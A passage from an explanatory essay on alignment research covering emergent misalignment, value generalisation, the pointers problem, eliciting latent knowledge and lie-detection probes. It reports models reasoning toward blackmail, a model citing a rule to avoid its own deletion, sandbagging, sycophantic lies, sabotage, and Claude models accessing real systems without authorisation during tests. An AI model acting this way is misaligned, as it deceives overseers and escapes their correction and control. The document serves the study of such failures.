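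*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) raises doubts about how stable the phenomenon is. It reports that when a few good examples seemed to realign a misaligned model almost at once, much of the effect depended on the lengths of the responses in the training data. When the researchers removed the length difference and kept the meaning the same, they could make the model misaligned and aligned again repeatedly. Length could also confound comparisons of explained and unexplained examples, because explanations usually make answers longer.

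### Which values move together?

Training on a good value can have unexpected effects too. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, cite evidence that training models to be more empathetic can make them more likely to promote conspiracy theories. To study such effects, they trained models on 49 values from Claude's constitution, one at a time, and measured how each model's choices changed on 66 values.

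Their score is the share of the possible improvement that training achieved. Suppose a model acts on honesty in 60% of test cases, and training it on kindness raises this to 80%. The score is (0.8 − 0.6)/(1 − 0.6) = 0.5, because training corrected half of the cases in which the model had not acted on honesty.

The researchers then tried to predict these effects before training. They first compared text embeddings of short descriptions of the values, but the similarity barely predicted the effects, with a correlation of 0.05. They got much better predictions, with a correlation of up to 0.45, by comparing the model's internal activity when it gave answers that supported or opposed each value. A perfect prediction of this type would have reached about 0.89.

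This is a problem for anyone who hopes to work out a value's effects from its definition. It is much less of a problem for inferential role semantics, because the similarity of two short descriptions is a poor measure of the inferences that a value supports. The better method used observations of the model as it applied the value, which is closer to measuring the value's role, but it still left most of the variation unexplained.

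### A new concept, a new motive or a new character?

These studies show that teaching a model the reasons for a value can change its behaviour. The change could come from what the model counts as harmful, how much weight it gives to harm, or which character it portrays. A change of character need not change the model's concepts, since an actor needs the same concept of poison to play a poisoner as to play a doctor.

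Much of the evidence suggests that the models' concepts stayed roughly the same. In Kutasov and colleagues' example of the reasoning that often precedes blackmail, a model notes that using someone's affair as leverage "could be considered blackmail", then decides that its goal matters more. A model trained on the advice conversations considers the same option but rejects it as manipulative. Both models recognise blackmail, but only the second treats it as a decisive reason to stop. If their stated reasoning is reliable, they differ mainly in motive.

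There is also good evidence that character matters. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the test gave the AI system a name other than Claude, even though the temptation was the same. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found that harmful fine-tuning of four open models strengthened internal features related to deception, sarcasm and manipulation. Strengthening a single feature in an aligned model could make as many as 62% of its answers misaligned. When the team searched a million web documents for text related to these features, they repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.

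However, harmful training doesn't always produce one consistent harmful persona. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned a Qwen model on six kinds of bad data. They asked each resulting model whether it was more like an aligned or a misaligned AI system. They also counted how many questions each model answered harmfully at least once in ten attempts.

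| Training data | Said it was like the misaligned system | Questions with a harmful response |
|---|---|---|
| Risky financial, extreme sports or bad medical advice | 96–100% | 87–93% |
| Insecure code | 0% | 65% |
| Bad security advice | 0% | 97% |
| Bad legal advice | 0% | 92% |

The model trained on insecure code also had to pick out its own answers from pairs. It did so 97% of the time when its answer was fairly harmless, but only 14% of the time when its answer was very harmful. This suggests the model could still tell harmful answers from harmless ones and didn't associate the harmful ones with itself. Its concept of harm seems to have survived the training better than its good behaviour did.

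Describing models in terms of characters may be misleading. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) considers whether harmful training damages a model's ability to keep different characters apart, and proposes an experiment to distinguish this from a simple shift towards a villainous character. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) objects to explaining models as if they were people, and looks instead at how the original model represents the harmful training data. This approach could explain why a lesson spreads, without assuming that the model has any view about who it is.

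A change in a model's motives is also a change in its concepts only if the way a concept guides action is part of the concept. Misuse of rules is harder to classify. A model that calls its own deletion a forbidden irreversible action might misunderstand the rule, or it might understand the rule and be using it as an excuse.

Developers could test this by asking the same model whether the rule forbids a company from deleting some other, unimportant program. If the model says yes, it probably misunderstands the rule. If it applies the rule only when its own survival is at stake, it probably understands the rule and needs a better motive.

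## Does a well-determined concept make a model safer to rely on?

A model that understands a rule but bends it to protect itself doesn't need a clearer concept, and nobody should rely on it. Before a company can rely on its model's concept of harm, four conditions have to hold:

- The model has the right concept.
- The company can locate that concept inside the model, and so check what the model is treating as harmful.
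- The concept governs what the model does.
- All this persists in conditions unlike those in training and testing.

Each condition can fail while the others hold.

| What fails | Example |
|---|---|
| Having the right concept | The company has found the state that controls refusals, and it works the same way everywhere, but it means WHAT RATERS MARK AS HARMFUL |
| Locating the concept | The model has the concept HARM and always acts on it, but the company is monitoring a different state that tracks rude language |
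| Governing conduct | The state for HARM becomes active, the company's monitor picks it up, and the model helps with the poisoning anyway |
| Persisting | Everything works in ordinary conversations, but a different state takes over when the model runs for days as an agent |

A richer inferential role most directly helps a model have the right concept. A model that always acts on HARM might be safe even if the company can't find the concept inside it, but the company would then have little reason to trust the model.

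### Caring about ghosts

It isn't always clear what it would mean to have the right concept. In *The Pointers Problem* (2020), the alignment researcher John Wentworth observes that people value things as their own model of the world describes them. They care about trees, cars and other people's happiness, which they infer from light and sound. Human values therefore depend on latent (inferred) variables in the human's model of the world, and an AI may model the world differently.

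People also care about the things themselves, not just their own estimates of them. Someone may hope that a person who went missing ten years ago is living happily, although they will never find out. Wentworth describes how an AI could miss this difference. The AI shows a person pictures from several possible worlds, some of which contain a genocide in a remote country, and asks them to rank the worlds. The person gives a low rank to a world whose pictures include news reports of mass graves, but most of the pictures show no sign of the killing. The AI concludes that people mind genocide only when it gets into the news.

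Ranking the AI's possible actions instead would work only if the person could predict what each action would lead to. Some actions may not even fit into the person's picture of the world, as genetic engineering wouldn't have fitted into a medieval farmer's. Watching what people choose doesn't solve the problem either, because their choices depend on what they expect to happen and don't reveal where those expectations are wrong. Their choices also don't reveal how much they care about strangers they will never affect.

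A request may also concern something that doesn't exist. Suppose a homeowner asks an AI not to harm the ghosts in the attic. The homeowner wants the ghosts to be happy, and wouldn't be satisfied with merely believing that they are. If there are no ghosts, nothing in an accurate model of the world corresponds to their happiness. The AI could adopt the homeowner's picture and reason from a false belief, or keep its own, in which the request has no clear meaning. The pointers problem is to work out what in the world, if anything, corresponds to a variable in someone else's model. In 2020, Wentworth considered it the main conceptual barrier to alignment.

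The concept GHOST already has a rich inferential role, since ghosts are supposed to be dead, walk through walls and haunt the places where they lived, but adding more inferences wouldn't give it anything to refer to. HARM does refer to something, because injuries are real. Still, some of what people count as harm, such as an insult to someone's dignity, may fit an AI's picture of the world less neatly than a broken leg does.

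### Would an AI form the same concepts anyway?

Wentworth also gives a reason for optimism. The word "tree" refers to a pattern that recurs all over the Earth, and anyone who examines one tree learns something about the others. Even an alien with a very different picture of the world could notice this pattern, because doing so improves predictions.

He later developed this idea into the *natural abstraction hypothesis*, which holds that very different minds will arrive at many of the same high-level concepts because the world makes those concepts useful. In the usual example, the molecules of a gas collide so often that the details of their movements soon stop mattering to anything far away, but the gas's temperature and pressure still matter. Anyone who wants to predict the gas's effects without tracking every molecule will end up with something like the concept of temperature.

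If harm is a natural abstraction, a capable AI will probably acquire the concept from ordinary training. Developers would then have to find the concept and connect it to the AI's behavior, much as the documents about cheese connected a model's preferences to a concept it already had.

Critics doubt that this extends to what people value. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist about alignment, argued in 2022 that a powerful AI wouldn't think with the concepts people use. In a 2023 review of the hypothesis, Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner objected that the existing theorems fell well short of its main claims. Researchers later found that capable models represent the same things as near neighbours, which gives the hypothesis some support, but only for fairly coarse similarities.

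Even if the hypothesis is true, we still can't tell from it which concept a model will use. What people believe is also a very useful abstraction for a system that has to satisfy them. A capable model trained on raters' marks might well have both HARM and WHAT RATERS MARK AS HARMFUL, and its answers could depend on either.

### Reporting what is true or what people would believe

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit founded by Paul Christiano, addressed this difficulty in a December 2021 report on *eliciting latent knowledge*. ARC asked how to get a model to report what it knows when people can't check the answer.

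In ARC's example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault. The AI predicts what the vault's camera will show, and to do this well it has learned how the vault works and which tricks thieves use. Its owners can watch the camera, but they want to know whether the diamond is really there, so they train a *reporter*, an extra component that reads the AI's internal activity and answers questions.

Suppose the owners ask whether the diamond is in the vault. They hope for a *direct translator*, which turns the AI's knowledge into answers. But they might get a *human simulator*, which answers with whatever a person watching the camera would believe.

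| What happened | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator | Answer a person would write |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief took the diamond | An empty stand | No | No | No |
| A thief took it and put a photograph in front of the camera | The diamond | No | Yes | Yes |

The owners could train on a million questions about uneventful days and obvious thefts, and both reporters would get every one right. The reporters would give different answers about the photograph, but people who rely on the camera would write down the wrong answer, so training would penalise the direct translator. If the owners discard every case that might have fooled them, both reporters will get all the remaining questions right.

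The owners could stage some thefts, put up a photograph, and write the answers from what they know. This would rule out a reporter that simulates somebody who only watches the camera, but not one that simulates a better-informed person. ARC was most concerned about facts that people couldn't establish even with a lot of help.

ARC also considered favoring the simpler reporter. This would work if simulating a person were always more complicated than translating from the AI's model of the world. But if that model is very unlike ours, translating from it might be more complicated. The pointers problem therefore reappears, because the reporter has to find whatever in the AI's model corresponds to "The diamond is in the vault".

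### Looking for truth inside a model

Some researchers look for truth in the model's internal activity instead of relying on its answers. They train a linear probe on this activity to separate true statements from false ones, then test it on other kinds of statements. People must already know which training statements are true. But if the probe has found the model's own representation of truth, it should also work on statements whose truth people don't know.

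Researchers often score a probe by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one. Guessing scores 0.5, and a score near 0 means the probe almost always ranks false statements above true ones.

Two studies from June 2025 reached conflicting results on how well truth probes generalise. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* found that probes trained on one task failed to transfer to others, which suggests that models represent truth differently in different subjects. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* found that probes generalised well, and that more capable models represented truth more consistently when a statement was negated.

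Part of the disagreement may come from which layers researchers probe. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France". From layer 4 onwards, these probes were almost perfect on similar statements. On negated statements, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", probes from layers 4 to 10 scored close to 0, because they had found a direction that matches truth in affirmative sentences and reverses it in negative ones. Probes trained on the same data in the middle layers handled both. When judging a statement required arithmetic or real counting, a usable truth direction appeared only in later layers.

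### Does more varied data make a better detector?

Varied training data should help a probe for the same reason that varied tasks can help a network. In a 2024 study by Junteng Liu and colleagues, probes trained on a single dataset lost roughly 25% of their accuracy on other datasets, but probes trained on more than 40 datasets generalised much better.

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, tested the idea on harder kinds of dishonesty. They began with statements that are true or false by definition, as matters of fact, in logic, in fiction or in ethics. They then added *sycophantic lies*, in which a model answers a science question and later switches to the answer preferred by a user who claims expertise. In another set, they prompted the model to pretend to be dishonest and counted true statements as lies, because these went against what the user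 expected.

| Probe trained on | Tested on | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| One of the five kinds of truth | The same kind | above 0.95 |
| One of the five kinds of truth | Sycophantic lies or reversed expectations | about 0.55 |
| Reversed expectations | The five kinds of truth | about 0.28 |
| Everything together | Each set | high on all of them |

The bottom row shows that some directions in the model separate honesty from dishonesty in every set, and that the narrower probes missed them. It doesn't show that a broadly trained probe would detect a new kind of lie, because this probe was trained on examples of every kind in the test. Ying and colleagues warn that it may miss new types of deception.

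Later results are mixed. *Did you lie?* (2026) retrained an existing probe on more varied examples and compared the two versions on 31 models. Median accuracy, with lies and honest answers weighted equally, was 0.84 for the original probe and 0.81 for the retrained one. Retraining improved accuracy on some models but lowered it from 0.95 to 0.82 on Qwen 3.5 27B.

*Telling FIBS* (2026) introduces a much larger collection of 163,016 transcripts in 28 families. Probes trained on it effectively detected both sabotage and deception that a model didn't put into words. For most of the models studied, all the transcripts came from other sources, so their probes never trained on those models' own lies.

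More data helps only if it separates the intended concept from others that fit the same examples. An actor who says something false on stage isn't lying, so a detector trained only on sincere speakers could have learned either FALSE or LIE. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) examines eight earlier probes on conversations in which models play characters who contradict the facts. The mix of training data affected how well a probe separated its intended concept from concepts that happened to occur with it. A probe also learns from examples, which can leave its concept undetermined, as the raters' marks did for the flagging model.

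Lies about dangerous knowledge are especially hard to detect. The Liars' Bench collection includes a test of what models say about their own knowledge in harmful contexts (*Beyond Liars' Bench*, 2026). According to *The Geometry of Lies* (2026), the collection's creators tried three probes on this test, and only the one trained on the benchmark itself detected the lies.

When a probe fails, the model may still contain the information the probe needed. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) starts from deceptive answers in role-play, then tests for deception about insider trading and for *sandbagging* (deliberate underperformance). The 100 directions in which the model's role-play activity varied most contained enough information to separate honest from deceptive answers in every test. But training a probe only on role-play may not determine which combination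 of those directions it should use.

### A direction that detects but doesn't steer

A probe can find a concept that has little to do with how the model behaves. Ying and colleagues added truth directions to the internal activity of a smaller Llama model and measured how strongly the model favoured correct answers to factual questions over wrong ones. Most directions specific to one kind of truth slightly increased this preference. The general direction, which detected falsehood well in every set, slightly reduced it.

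Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction may be a blend of specific directions, readable by a probe but not used by the model. The effects were small and rarely changed which answer the model preferred. The test also used factual questions, which suited the directions derived from factual data. Even so, a company that found a general direction for harm couldn't assume that strengthening it would make the model more careful.

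### The agent that ran past the coin

Older experiments with game-playing agents showed that an agent can act on the wrong concept even when the reward is exactly what the developers intended. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) used CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left of each level and avoids enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level.

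When the researchers moved the coin, the agent usually ignored it and ran to the end of the level. It still avoided obstacles competently in the new levels, but it seemed to be following GO RIGHT instead of GET THE COIN. Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralisation*, and distinguish it from the more familiar failure in which an agent does nothing sensible in a new situation.

The agent may have had more than one wrong goal. This type of agent has an *actor*, which chooses moves, and a *critic*, which estimates how much reward is coming. The critic gave high estimates at the end of a level whether or not a coin was there, and its estimates were highest next to the end wall. When the researchers made this wall passable, the actor ran through it in all 114 cases where it got that far. The critic had apparently learned to value reaching the wall, while the actor had learned to go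 right.

The training levels already varied widely in layout, but that didn't prevent the mistake. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the levels greatly reduced it, and doing so in more levels reduced it further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeats the experiment with coins spread over the rightmost fifth of each level, which was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. *CoinRun* (2023) describes a different method, in which the agent kept learning in levels with moved coins but received no information about rewards there. That agent also learned to go for the coin.

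A little variation in training isn't always enough to teach an agent the intended goal. In a maze game, Langosco and colleagues always put a piece of cheese in the upper right corner, and the agent learned to go to that corner. When they let the cheese appear anywhere in a region around the corner, the agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large. In another maze, they rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow line, which left open whether colour or shape mattered. When they then offered it a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem in 89% of the cases they counted.

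Moving the coin worked because the game rewarded the agent for reaching the coin itself. If a person had rewarded the agent for reaching the right-hand end, believing the coin must be there, the agent would still have been rewarded after the coin moved. Raters' marks are more like that person's rewards. A model that flags whatever raters would mark keeps getting a high reward in new cases, so its developers' main problem is that they are rewarding the wrong thing.

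### New training and new surroundings

A concept that the company has located and tested can later move within the model. Ying and colleagues compared Llama models before and after *post-training*, the stage that turns a text predictor into a chat assistant. When probes trained on other kinds of truth were used to detect sycophantic lies, their score fell from 0.74 to 0.62 in the 70-billion-parameter model and from 0.74 to 0.59 in the 8-billion-parameter model. A company that relies on a detector should therefore retest it after each round of training.

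Surroundings can change too. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. Their instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the open internet. A model with a good concept of unauthorised access could do this if it believed its instructions, since breaking into a simulated system wrongs nobody. A model that suspected the systems were real and didn't care could also do it, and the break-in alone wouldn't show which kind of model it was.

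### Safe because it can't do much harm

Developers have to make an overall judgement from evidence of this kind. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed in its models. The argument draws on experience with earlier models, how Anthropic trained the current ones, and its alignment tests. The report also acknowledges that models may recognise when they are being tested more often than Anthropic believes, and that their abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

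METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July 2026. But they thought so mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because safeguards or alignment training had made them safe. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

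The review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact it but removed nothing.

Jurkovic and colleagues didn't find that alignment training had failed, but their judgement implies that a July model would probably have been unable to cause a catastrophe even if it had the wrong concept of harm, or had the right one and no inclination to act on it. That reason for confidence weakens as models become more capable. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again rated the catastrophic risk from the July models as low, this time from automating AI research, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

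To rely on alignment training instead, developers would need evidence of how models capable of serious harm behave in situations they don't recognise as tests.
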